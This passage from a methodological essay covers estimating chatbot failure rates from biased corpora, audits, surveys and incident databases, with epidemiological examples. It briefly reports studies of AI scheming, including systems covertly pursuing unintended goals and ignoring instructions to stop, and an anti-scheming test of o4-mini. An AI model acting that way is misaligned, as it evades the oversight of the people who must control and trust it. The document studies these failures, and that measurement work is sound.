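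apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the classifier flags 2% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99. The true rate is 0.01 / 0.79, or 1.27%. In 10,000 conversations, the classifier finds about 101 of the 127 real failures and raises 99 false alarms. If the specificity is 0.98, false alarms alone account for the whole 2% and the corrected rate is zero. At 0.97, the formula gives a negative rate.

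A one-percentage-point change in specificity therefore moves the estimated failure rate from zero to more than 1%. If human reviewers check 500 harmless conversations and find that the classifier flagged five, the estimated specificity is 0.99, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.977 to 0.997. Across that interval, the corrected failure rate goes from zero to 2.1%. Reviewers would need to check many thousands of harmless conversations to measure a failure rate well below 1% in this way.

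A Bayesian model handles this better than the formula alone because it treats sensitivity and specificity as unknowns with their own priors. The first equation links the flagged share to the source's real failure rate p_i, and the bias parameter links p_i to θ as before. The posterior can't include negative failure rates, and uncertainty about the classifier widens the interval for θ. Lambros and Wilson's *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* uses a related model to correct counts of AI security incidents.

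### The floor on precision

In the example with the corpus and the histories, the 95% interval extends a factor of 2.70 either side of the estimate. A corpus a hundred times larger with the same raw rate would reduce that factor only to 2.67, because uncertainty about the biases limits how narrow the interval can be.

The limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose there are k sources, each so large that sampling error disappears. Source i then gives an exact reading of logit θ + b_i. Suppose also that every bias has the same standard deviation τ, and that any two biases have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always equal. The best estimate of logit θ is the average of the k readings, after subtracting the expected biases. Its error is the average of the k remaining biases. The variance of that average is the sum of k variances of τ² and k(k − 1) covariances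 of ρτ², divided by k²:

(kτ² + k(k − 1)ρτ²) / k² = τ² (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With a flat prior on logit θ, the posterior standard deviation is τ × sqrt((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k), and more data from the same sources cannot reduce it. Turner and colleagues note the same kind of limit for sets of biased medical studies.

If τ is 1, a source is off by less than a factor of 2.7 about two-thirds of the time. That is comparable to OpenAI's predictions from WildChat, which missed the rates in its own traffic by an average factor of 2.44. The table gives the 95% interval on the odds when τ is 1, as a factor by which to multiply or divide the estimate.

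| Number of sources | Independent biases (ρ = 0) | Correlated biases (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 4.0 |

If the biases are independent, they tend to cancel, and with enough sources the estimate could get as close to the truth as desired. If their correlation is 0.5, an estimate from four sources is uncertain by a factor of 4.7 in either direction, and an unlimited number of sources would only reduce that to a factor of 4.

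This approach depends on independence between the sources' biases, whereas capture–recapture depends on independence between lists. Two sources with no conversation in common can still be wrong for the same reason. A person in a suicidal crisis may avoid a public chat site, decline to donate a chat history and leave the subject out of a survey. All three sources would then understate the failure rate around suicide, and combining them wouldn't help much. Using one language model to grade transcripts from every source would create another shared bias. Turner and colleagues expect biases to be positively correlated across medical trials too. Their method ignores this correlation, so they concede that their adjusted intervals are probably too narrow.

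The data provide very little information about bias that all the sources share. If four sources all show a failure rate of 0.05%, the true rate may be 0.05% with no bias in any source, or 0.5% with each source missing nine failures in ten. Comparing the sources shows only how their biases differ, and here every difference is zero. The data don't identify the shared bias, so only the prior constrains it.

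### HIV in prenatal clinics and in England

Ades and Cliffe's 2002 synthesis is small and easy to follow. Its purpose was to help decide whether prenatal clinics should test every woman for HIV or only those at high risk. They divided the women into three groups: those born in sub-Saharan Africa, those who injected drugs, and everyone else. They used twelve sources to estimate the size of each group, the share infected in each, and the share of infections already diagnosed.

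None of the twelve sources measured the HIV rate in the third group directly, but it follows from the other figures. Blood tests found HIV in 254 of 102,287 pregnant women, or 0.248%. Women born in sub-Saharan Africa were 10.6% of the total and 1.6% of them had HIV, which accounts for 0.173 percentage points. Drug injectors were 1.4% of the total and 2.1% of them had HIV, which adds 0.029. The remaining 0.047 points come from the third group, the other 88% of women, so about 0.05% of them had HIV.

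A further set of tests found 74 infections among 136,139 women born outside sub-Saharan Africa. The direct surveys of drug injectors imply that injectors accounted for 59% of those infections, while data on strains of the virus imply about 5%. The strain estimate depends on only 31 infected women and on assumptions about which strain each group carries, but even the top of its 95% interval is about a quarter.

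Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013) used this model in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* to show how to look for such conflicts systematically. For each source, they made two estimates of the quantity it measures, one from that source alone and one from the other eleven. They drew many pairs of values from the two posteriors and took the difference within each pair. If the two estimates are compatible, the differences fall on both sides of zero. The conflict p-value is twice the share of differences on the less common side, so a value near zero signals a conflict. Two of the twelve sources, both surveys of drug injectors, clearly failed the check. One had found 12 injectors among 882 women, and the other 10 infections among 473 injectors.

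Such a check shows that something is wrong, but not whether the surveys are unrepresentative or an assumption elsewhere in the model is false. Running many checks also produces false alarms. If twelve independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46%.

The national model for England works on the same principle at a much larger scale. Presanis, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Trends in undiagnosed HIV prevalence in England*, divided the population aged 15 to 74 by risk group, ethnicity, gender, age, region and year. For each subgroup,

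undiagnosed infections = population × share in the risk group × share infected × (1 − share of infections diagnosed).

The data came from the census, a national survey of sexual behaviour, clinic records, a register of diagnosed patients and several smaller surveys, some of them plainly biased. One survey tested gay men at venues in London, who are probably at higher risk than gay men in general, so its HIV infection rate would be too high for the whole group. The model therefore uses only the survey's odds ratio of infection between men who had attended a sexual health clinic and men who hadn't. That ratio is unbiased if sampling at venues overstates the odds by the same factor in both groups. Another survey asked people who inject drugs and have HIV whether they had ever received a diagnosis. Some would be reluctant to admit it, so the model treats the proportion who said yes as a lower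 limit. The model also treats an earlier capture–recapture estimate of the number of people who inject drugs as a lower limit, and allows the true number to be up to four times as high.

The number of people with undiagnosed HIV fell from 11,600 (8,300 to 17,700) in 2013 to 5,900 (4,400 to 8,700) in 2019. The model fitted nearly all of the data well. For gay and bisexual men, a separate method based on diagnoses and immune-cell counts gave consistent results, but it is only a partly independent check because both use diagnosis records.

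More recent figures show how much the structure of the model matters. HIV Prevention England's *Understanding HIV Testing in England 2025 Report* (2026) put the number of people in England with undiagnosed HIV in 2024 at about 4,700. Three months later, the UK Health Security Agency's *HIV Action Plan monitoring and evaluation framework* (2026) gave 6,000 (4,600 to 8,900) for the same year, over a quarter higher. The agency had changed how the model treats patients who drop out of care and revised the sizes of the risk groups, which probably explains most of the difference.

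These estimates also start from much more complete data than outsiders have on chatbots. Clinics in England report every diagnosis, and by 2019 about 94% of people living with HIV had been diagnosed, so the model has to infer only the remaining 6%. Public evidence probably covers a tiny share of chatbot failures, and no register of the rest exists.

### The severity of the 2009 influenza pandemic

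Early in the 2009 influenza pandemic, health officials wanted to know what share of people with symptoms would die. Dividing confirmed deaths by confirmed cases gives a poor answer, because people with mild cases rarely get tested. Outsiders have the same difficulty when they use incident reports to estimate how often a chatbot fails.

*The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States* (Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2009) breaks the risk of death into steps, each with its own source. The main analysis uses New York's records to estimate the risk of death in hospital and Milwaukee's to estimate how often patients who saw a doctor went into hospital. Telephone surveys and outbreak investigations suggested that 42% to 58% of people with symptoms saw a doctor. The model treats the recorded cases at each step as a sample of the true cases, with a prior on the chance of detection.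 For patients who saw a doctor, the prior on testing and reporting runs from 20% to 35%, and for deaths the prior on detection is centred on 90%.

With these priors, an estimated 2.7% of hospital patients died and 2.9% of those who saw a doctor entered hospital. Multiplying these by the share of people with symptoms who saw a doctor, roughly a half, gives 0.04%, and deaths outside hospital add about 0.01 percentage points. The final estimate was that 0.048% of people with symptoms died (0.026% to 0.096%). Assuming perfect detection at every step would have given 0.081%.

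The researchers then replaced the denominator with one based on a telephone survey, in which about 12% of New Yorkers reported a flu-like illness. They assumed all of these people had pandemic influenza. The estimated risk of death was 0.007% (0.005% to 0.009%), about a seventh of the first estimate. The two 95% intervals don't overlap, although the same team used the same New York deaths in both analyses.

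Each interval is correct only if its assumptions are. The second analysis allowed for sampling error in the survey but assumed the survey was unbiased. The researchers had reason to doubt that, because around a fifth of New Yorkers had reported similar symptoms in surveys of the same kind in 2003, when little influenza was circulating. They concluded that the truth probably lay between the two estimates, and treated the lower one as a lower bound. A model with a parameter for the survey's bias could have combined both estimates in one interval, which would have been much wider than either of the original intervals.

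An outside estimate of chatbot failures that relies on one denominator needs a second analysis of this kind before its interval means much.

The English influenza model, which Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues also examined, let detection vary in the same way. The prior for the share of deaths detected came from a capture–recapture study, so the two methods can work together. The model had two sources of evidence on the number of people with symptoms. The first combined blood tests for antibodies with a prior for the share of infections that cause symptoms. The second combined official case estimates, based on visits to doctors, with the data on severe cases. The researchers suspected that the official estimates were too low, and the conflict p-values were below 0.1 in the children's age groups. They found no conflict among adults, but only because so few adults had given blood that the antibody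 estimate was compatible with almost any value.

The conflict was also easy to miss because the full model fitted the data adequately. It showed up in the model's estimate of the share of infections that cause symptoms, which was far below its prior and implausibly low.

### Whether the priors decide the answer

The main objection to this method is that the result depends on the priors, so an analyst can get any failure rate by choosing suitable ones. This is partly right. In the example of the corpus and the histories, suppose the assessors had believed that each source's recorded failure rate was half as large, relative to the true rate, as they originally thought. The estimate would double from 0.08% to 0.16%, the interval would be just as narrow in relative terms, and nothing in the counts would contradict the change.

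Priors don't have to come from one analyst. In the study of Rhesus-negative women, the estimates based on each assessor's opinions separately ranged only from 0.25 to 0.31. This suggests that the result depended little on the choice of assessor, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the four assessors wrote the paper and had agreed on the checklists together. A panel on chatbots could include people who disagree about the companies, and could publish each member's ranges. Official statistics already use this sort of judgement. *Value of Information* lists expert belief alongside routine records and surveys as inputs to the HIV model for London.

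Priors on a source's bias can sometimes come from measurement. OpenAI's comparison of its own traffic with WildChat, a public corpus, is evidence about WildChat's bias, but only for the kinds of failure that OpenAI tested.

Analysts can also vary the priors and report how the estimate changes. If the estimated failure rate stays above some level under every prior a reasonable critic proposes, that level is worth taking seriously. If the estimate changes by a factor of seven, as it did for influenza, readers need to know that more than the central estimate.

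Conflict checks are the third defence, but they are weak when the evidence is as poor as it is for chatbots. In the example, the corrected failure rates of 0.067% and 0.10% agree well, but the bias priors are so wide that a check at the 5% level would flag a conflict only if the rates differed by a factor of more than seven. An analyst can also remove a conflict by adding bias. Rosinska, Gwiazda and colleagues (2015) did this in *Bayesian evidence synthesis to estimate HIV prevalence*, repeating their analysis for Poland with bias parameters to improve the model's fit. Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues list this among the legitimate ways to resolve a conflict, along with dropping a source. But a bias parameter added after the analyst has seen a mismatch will usually remove the mismatch whether or not the bias is real. Assessors should therefore set the bias ranges before anyone compares the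 sources.

None of these defences works against a bias that all the sources share, because experts can overlook it during elicitation and conflict checks only compare the sources with one another. Detecting it requires a source whose bias is known, such as an anchor sample drawn at random from all conversations.

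## Bounds without a model, and the case against pooling

An evidence synthesis needs an assumption about the bias that all its sources share, and capture–recapture needs one about the events that no list contains. Some researchers prefer to start without such assumptions and see how much the data alone can establish. Their main influence is the economist Charles Manski, who has worked since 1989 on what he calls partial identification. A quantity is partially identified if the data and the assumptions narrow it to a range but not a single value.

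### The worst case

Suppose a source covers a share f of all conversations and finds a failure rate r among them. The overall failure rate is then a weighted average,

overall rate = f × r + (1 − f) × u,

where u is the failure rate in the conversations that the source doesn't cover. The source contains no evidence about u, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall rate therefore lies between f × r and f × r + (1 − f).

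If a corpus holds one conversation in a thousand and 2% of its conversations are failures, the overall failure rate is between 0.002% and 99.9%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, does the same calculation for a sample with missing outcomes and notes that the width of the range equals the unobserved share. Doubling the corpus with more data from the same site would lower the upper bound only to 99.8%. Real corpora also cover a much smaller share of conversations. ChatGPT handles at least 62 billion conversations a year on the estimate given earlier, and WildChat's 478,498 English transcripts are fewer than one in 100,000 of that number.

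According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. In 1977 he still described such values as too large to be useful.

Manski thinks researchers who get a wide range should admit they can't draw the conclusion they wanted. The usual alternative is to assume the missing data resemble the observed data, which here means setting u equal to r and gives an overall failure rate of exactly 2%. He calls this kind of precision "incredible certitude". His Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

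Many assumptions fall between assuming nothing and assuming that u equals r. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes bounded-variation assumptions, which limit how far the unobserved average can be from the observed one. If the failure rate in the unseen conversations is at most 8 percentage points above the corpus's 2%, the ceiling drops from 99.9% to 10%. The analyst chooses the 8 points instead of estimating them from the corpus, so a critic knows exactly which number to dispute. A bias prior also restricts the gap, but it makes a stronger claim than a limit does because it assigns a probability to every possible size of gap.

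### Why a floor is easier to defend than a ceiling

The floor from the first section, verified failures divided by the largest plausible number of conversations, holds even in the worst case, because a verified failure is still a failure whatever happened in the unseen conversations. A new source can only raise the floor. Mengesha and colleagues' figure for self-harm conversations is also a lower bound.

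The lower bound depends on whether the analyst can match entries across lists. In the three-list example, an analyst who can't match them can claim only the 106 failures on the longest list, because every failure on the two shorter lists might also be on it. Matching raises the bound to 224. Adding the lengths of the lists gives 262, which counts some failures more than once.

An upper bound on the failure rate, by contrast, requires evidence about conversations without failures and an assumption that links them to the conversations nobody saw.

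### The ceiling from an audit that finds nothing

Audits are the most likely source of this evidence. Suppose an auditor draws n conversations at random from some pool and finds no failures. "Zero is not a rate", as Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) put it in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, but it does give an upper limit. If the failure rate in the pool is r, the chance that all n conversations go well is (1 − r)^n. The 95% ceiling is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

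(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If an audit of 3,000 conversations finds no failures, the ceiling on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of audits of that size would find at least one failure. For an audit of n conversations, the ceiling is about 4.7/n if it finds one failure and about 6.3/n if it finds two.

Reichherzer and colleagues mention a test by Schoen and others in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, trained not to scheme, never misgraded in 2,800 runs. That puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.11%, which would still allow a million failures in a billion runs. They add that if two models each complete 2,000 runs without a failure, those results can't show which is safer. In their own example, measuring the two rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

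All of this applies only to the pool from which the auditor drew, and users may have a different mix of conversations. Sort the conversations into kinds, and let κ be a number such that no kind is more than κ times as common among users as in the audit. If the chatbot fails equally often within each kind in both settings, then

rate among users = sum over kinds of (share among users × failure rate)
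≤ sum over kinds of (κ × share in the audit × failure rate)
= κ × rate in the audit.

The upper bound on the failure rate for users is therefore 3κ/n. With 3,000 clean conversations and κ = 10, the bound is 1%. Getting it back to 0.1% would take 30,000 clean conversations.

Outsiders can't measure κ without knowing how people use the chatbot, but they can limit it through the design of the audit. If the auditor divides the conversations equally among ten kinds that together cover all use, each kind makes up 10% of the audit. None can make up more than 100% of use, so κ can't exceed 10. For this limit to hold, the auditor's conversations of each kind, such as those about medication, have to resemble users' real conversations of that kind.

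Other mistakes can also make the ceiling too low. If the audit leaves out some kinds of conversation entirely, their whole share of use has to be added to the ceiling, because all of those conversations might be failures. With κ = 10 and 1% of use missing, the ceiling for 3,000 clean conversations is 2%. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, 3/n rises to 3.75/n. The chatbot also has to respond to the auditor as it does to its users. Kirgis and colleagues found that this was not always the case when they compared ChatGPT's website with its API.

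### Combining bounds

Several valid bounds on the same failure rate can be combined by intersecting them, or keeping only the values that satisfy them all. The result runs from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound. Suppose the failure is inventing a court case, and there are four pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus with 0.1% of conversations, 2% of them failures | 0.002% | 99.9% |
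| 60 verified failures in at most 300 billion conversations | 0.00000002% | 100% |
| Audit with no failures in 3,000 draws, κ = 10 | 0% | 1% |
| Failure possible only in conversations about law, at most 3% of the total | 0% | 3% |
| All four | 0.002% | 1% |

The final range still spans a factor of 500, but no single source provides it, and the analyst didn't need to match events or weight the sources. The audit's ceiling holds only with 95% confidence. If two bounds in a table like this each hold with 95% confidence, their intersection may hold with only 90%. To keep 95% overall, the analyst can calculate each at 97.5%, which changes 3/n to 3.7/n.

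The narrowest range can add nothing to a combined bound. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose records put their patients' probability of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If we can credibly assume that patients do equally well with all three, the probability must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The second and third ranges alone give this result, although the first is the narrowest.

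Sometimes no value satisfies every bound. The public corpus in the previous section had a failure rate of 0.04%, and the donated histories had a rate of 0.20%. Suppose both sources were so large that sampling error didn't matter, and an analyst assumed each rate was within a factor of two of the true rate. The corpus would then put the true rate between 0.02% and 0.08%, and the histories would put it between 0.10% and 0.40%. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one assumption is false, but the data can't show which.

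*Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) deals with the same problem in economics. Its no-assumption bounds are never empty, but adding an assumption can make them empty. It defines the falsification point as the smallest relaxation of the assumption at which the bounds overlap again. In the example, the assumption has to be relaxed by a factor of 2.24 (the square root of 5), where the two ranges meet at 0.09%.

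A very narrow intersection can therefore be a bad sign. If the analyst assumed a factor of 2.3, the intersection would run from 0.087% to 0.092%, which looks extremely precise but is narrow only because the assumption is close to being false. A factor of 3 gives 0.067% to 0.12%, and a factor of 5 gives 0.04% to 0.20%.

### What a large biased corpus is worth

An analyst who finds these ranges too wide may want to go back to the largest corpus and trust its size. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives a formula for how much that size is worth. For an average taken over any part of a population,

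error = ρ × sqrt((1 − f) / f) × σ,

where f is the share of the population in the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which for a failure rate r is sqrt(r(1 − r)). The correlation ρ is calculated over all conversations, between being in the source and being a failure. It is zero if failures are exactly as likely as other conversations to be included.

The formula is exact and needs no assumption about how the sample was selected. The error of the average equals the covariance between inclusion and outcome, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × sqrt(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by f gives the formula.

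If a corpus contains a million conversations out of a billion, with a true failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.0995, or 1.6 percentage points. The failure rate in the corpus would then be about 2.6%, and the usual 95% interval for a million conversations would run from 2.54% to 2.60%.

To find out how many random conversations would be equally accurate, set the squared error equal to σ²/m, the variance of the average of m random draws. This gives

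m = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²) = 0.001 / (0.999 × 0.000025) ≈ 40.

The million conversations are worth about 40 random ones. The formula for m contains the share f but not the size of the corpus, so 1,000 conversations out of a million would also be worth about 40.

Meng found a correlation of about this size in survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as those of 400 people chosen at random. He calls the general problem the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog post on the same subject, attributes the problem to error bars that count only sampling error instead of total error.

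The figure of 0.005 shouldn't be applied to chatbots without checking what it implies. In the example, it means that a failure is 2.6 times as likely as the average conversation to be in the corpus. That is plausible, since OpenAI's predictions from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44. But if the true failure rate were 0.01%, the same correlation would mean that the failure rate in the corpus would be 0.17%, about 17 times too high, which would require much stronger selection for failures. The correlation also can't be −0.005 in the example, because the corpus would already contain no failures at −0.0032. For rare failures, it is easier to argue about how over-represented they are than about ρ.

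Meng's formula assumes that the recorded values are accurate. *Big data, big problems* (2021), which defends a large online survey about COVID-19 against critics who had used the formula, stresses that the formula doesn't directly apply when there is measurement error. A corpus graded by a classifier has measurement error, so its total error could be larger or smaller than the formula gives. The article also argues that the survey was suitable for several important purposes that its critics hadn't considered.

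The formula is a strong argument against pooling sources in proportion to their size. Suppose an analyst adds 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, 1% of them failures, to the million in the corpus. The pooled failure rate is still 2.6%. If the corpus is instead counted as 40 conversations, its effective sample size, the rate is 1.06%. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests, but he says it would be "foolish to ignore" the large ones.

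The right weights depend on ρ, however. Pollsters can calculate ρ after an election, once the votes are counted, but outsiders never get a count of a chatbot's failures to compare with their corpora.

### Collectors who decline to give a rate

*The Agent Incident Registry* declines to infer rates from its records. It began with 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487. Capture–recapture would use those duplicates to estimate how many incidents are missing, but the paper says it "cannot reveal how many events were never disclosed", because the sources overlap and were not sampled at random. Strictly, this is right, since the overlap is informative only with an added assumption about how the sources depend on one another.

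A figure from such a collection also depends on who reports. Among 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved actual harm rather than a demonstration of what could go wrong. Without the ten websites that contributed the most records, the share is 40%. In the full catalogue, actual harm occurred in two of the 199 vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed responsibly and in 87 of the 92 failures without any attacker. A year in which researchers disclosed more vulnerabilities would therefore appear safer, because a smaller share of its records would involve actual harm.

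The registry does use worst-case bounds for one uncertainty. In 113 records, it was debatable whether the AI agent, a person or an attack on the system caused the event. The compilers assigned all of these records first to minimise and then to maximise the share of harmful records. Among the records in which an agent acted, that share ranged from 27% to 42%. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests applying Manski's bounds to incident databases but doesn't do so.

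The registry's compilers cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent. It collects voluntary reports, merges those that describe the same incident, and states that the reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen overall or to identify a stable trend.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared chats in which an AI system seemed to be scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers didn't intend. Including milder, related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction to stop, they found 698 separate incidents in 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. They say that such transcripts can't establish how often the behaviour occurs, because nobody knows how many interactions went well. They believe the true rate is "almost certainly higher"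 than their data suggest, and that only AI companies' internal monitoring could show by how much.

The count of 698 incidents should be treated with caution, even as a floor. A language model scored the posts from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted every incident that scored at least 5. Of the 698, 516 scored exactly 5, a grade for evidence that is clear but partial, minor or of doubtful credibility, and 182 scored higher. The researchers had checked the model against two human reviewers on 52 posts, and it agreed with their consensus slightly better than the reviewers had agreed with each other. This supports the scoring but doesn't show that the screenshots are genuine. A floor meant to hold in the worst case should probably start from 182 or fewer.

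The researchers do make a claim about the trend. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed an initial screening for scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Comparing the two helps rule out that people simply talked about scheming more. But several companies released more capable agents during those months, and people may have used them more or become more likely to post good evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these explanations and say their method can't reliably track changes in how prone the systems are to scheme. Following NASA's rule against inferring trends seems safer here.

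### Whether refusing to pool helps anyone

If a collector declines to publish a rate, other people can still infer one. A minister may read that scheming incidents rose almost fivefold, that GPT-5 broke OpenAI's standard in 9% of its hardest tests about self-harm, and that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. She will then form some idea of how common failures are. In doing so she gives each source a weight and allows for some bias, but nobody, including her, can inspect the weights. An analyst who pools the sources openly at least has to write the weights down.

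This is a good argument for combining sources in public, but not necessarily for publishing a single estimate. Newspapers will quote a central figure without its assumptions, and another team will make different assumptions and publish a different figure, as happened with the two influenza estimates that differed by a factor of seven. Manski calls such contradictory predictions "dueling certitudes".

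He also argues that a decision-maker doesn't need a single estimate. One rule he recommends is minimax regret, under which the decision-maker works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight and picks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest.

Suppose a safeguard costs 500 units per 100,000 conversations and prevents every failure, and each failure does 10 units of harm. The failure rate is somewhere between 0.002% and 1%, as in the example of the invented court cases. If a regulator requires the safeguard and the rate is 0.002%, the regulator spends 500 to prevent 20 units of harm, a regret of 480. If the regulator doesn't require it and the rate is 1%, the harm is 10,000 and the regret is 9,500, so the regulator should require the safeguard. If an audit with 50,000 clean conversations and κ = 10 had lowered the ceiling to 0.06%, the regret from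 not requiring the safeguard would be at most 100, and the regulator should not require it.

The ceiling determines the result in both cases, which limits how useful the most cautious position can be. With a ceiling of 99.9%, the rule would recommend the safeguard for almost any kind of failure, including kinds nobody has seen. To distinguish serious risks from trivial ones, a regulator would have to accept some assumption about unseen conversations.

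Analysts could publish a series of ranges instead of one, each adding an assumption, so that readers can use the narrowest range whose assumptions they accept. For the invented court cases, the corpus alone gives a range of 0.002% to 99.9%. The ceiling falls to 3% for readers who accept the estimate of how many conversations are about law, and to 1% for those who also accept the audit with κ = 10.

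## Whether the sources record the same events

Of the three approaches, only capture–recapture needs the same failure to appear in more than one source. The other two still have to convert counts of people or reports into counts of conversations.

Audits involve no real users, so they don't record the same events as the other sources. An analyst could match an anonymous transcript in a public corpus to a news story only by its wording, and there would be few matches to find. WildChat contains fewer than one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's yearly conversations, so even if it were a random sample, it would have at most about a 6% chance of containing at least one of 6,000 failures reported elsewhere. A survey respondent who says that a chatbot gave dangerous advice at some point last year provides no date or transcript to look up.

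That leaves incident reports, complaints and lawsuits, which are the kind of lists capture–recapture requires. Lawsuits are the easiest to match because each names a plaintiff, a product and usually a period. Complaints would make the longest lists, but companies hold most of them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that he founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments to share their own incident records, and that after eight years this hasn't happened as he hoped. Companies collect user complaints and bug reports, but they hesitate to describe them as harms because plaintiffs' lawyers could obtain the records. Outsiders mostly have to rely on lists drawn from the news and the courts.

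### How long the lists would have to be

If a chatbot fails N times, two independent lists of n1 and n2 of those failures share n1 × n2 / N on average, by the two-list formula. With 4 million failures in a year, two such lists of equal length would need roughly 6,300 entries each to share ten. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor had 9,218, for all AI systems and all years. Even if all of them were failures of the same chatbot in the same year, independent lists of those lengths would share only three or four.

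An estimate based on ten shared failures is also rough. When ten are expected, chance could easily produce five or eighteen, so the 95% interval for the total would run from about 2.2 million to 8.3 million. For the lists to share a hundred failures, each would need 20,000 entries.

Lists of a single kind of chatbot failure are far shorter than this. Mengesha and colleagues searched incident databases for US cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. After removing duplicates and stories that weren't about a specific person, they had one case from 2024 and three from 2025. If two lists of three cases were identical, the formula would give a total of three. That might be a fair estimate of how many cases become famous, but it would not count the bad replies that never led to a death or a lawsuit.

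A narrower definition makes the method more practical. If the failure is encouraging a user who then dies by suicide, and there are 400 such deaths in a year, two independent lists of 63 deaths each would share about ten.

### Conversations, people and incidents

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations are failures and every user has 50 conversations a year. If failures occur at random, a user's chance of avoiding them all year is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so about 39% of users experience at least one. A survey of users could report 39% and a corpus of conversations 1%, and both would be correct.

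But failures probably don't fall at random. If the rate is still 1% per conversation but all the failures happen to one-tenth of users, perhaps because those users are in distress, the chatbot fails in 10% of their conversations. Nearly all of those users experience a failure, but they are only about 10% of all users. Uneven use also lowers the share of users who experience a failure, though by less. If half the users have 10 conversations a year and half have 90, the average is still 50, but about 35% of users experience a failure when failures are random.

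The same problem arises in reverse when converting a share of users into a share of conversations. If 10% of surveyed users met a failure and each user had 50 conversations, the failure rate per conversation is 0.21% if failures are random and 1% if they are concentrated as in the last example. Without an assumption about clustering, the rate could be anywhere from 0.2%, if each affected user met one failure, to 10%, if all of their conversations failed.

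An incident is a different unit again. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, study reported AI incidents involving children, including the case of a 14-year-old who talked to a companion chatbot for months before he died by suicide. They point out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single reply crossing a safety threshold. A reviewer who graded the same transcripts one reply at a time might therefore find no failure where the incident list records one.

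Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a hard case, because an algorithm helped to accuse many families of fraud over an uncertain period. A database could record one incident or one per family. If two databases chose differently, almost none of their entries would match one to one.

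### Matching incident records in practice

News stories often cover several failures at once. Apart from records of individual deaths, injuries and lawsuits, Mengesha and colleagues found mostly composite accounts of how chatbots tend to respond to suicidal users. Paeth and colleagues add that journalists sometimes merge events into a larger narrative and leave out the details an editor would need to separate them. One record reproduced in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers both a glitch in Snapchat's chatbot in August 2023 and a test that April in which the chatbot gave inappropriate advice to supposed minors. An analyst who matched it to a record of only one of these events would miss the other.

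Repeated failures are also hard to match across sources. Paeth and colleagues note that when a chatbot has millions of users, even a small chance of a false answer will affect thousands of people. The AI Incident Database proposes recording repeats as "variants", which are events with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as an incident it already lists. This makes sense for a database meant to help engineers avoid repeating mistakes. But if one list records an invented court case as a variant of an earlier one, and another list records it as a new incident, their entries won't match.

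Software can find likely matches. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, used 3,805 reports that editors had already assigned to 815 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Their system turns each report and incident into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then ranks the incidents by how close they are to the report in meaning. The right incident was among the top three for 98.2% of test reports, or 77.2% when the system used only titles. A simpler method based on shared words did so for 58.4%. However, every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. When an analyst compares two lists, most entries have no counterpart, and the study didn't test whether the system can recognise such entries.

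Allmendinger and colleagues had to decide which records described the same incident when they combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, another public repository of AI incidents. They first joined records that shared an identifier or a link to the same article. Then they grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and asked a language model to divide each group into separate incidents. For doubtful pairs of records from the two smaller databases, they ran the model up to three times and took the majority answer.

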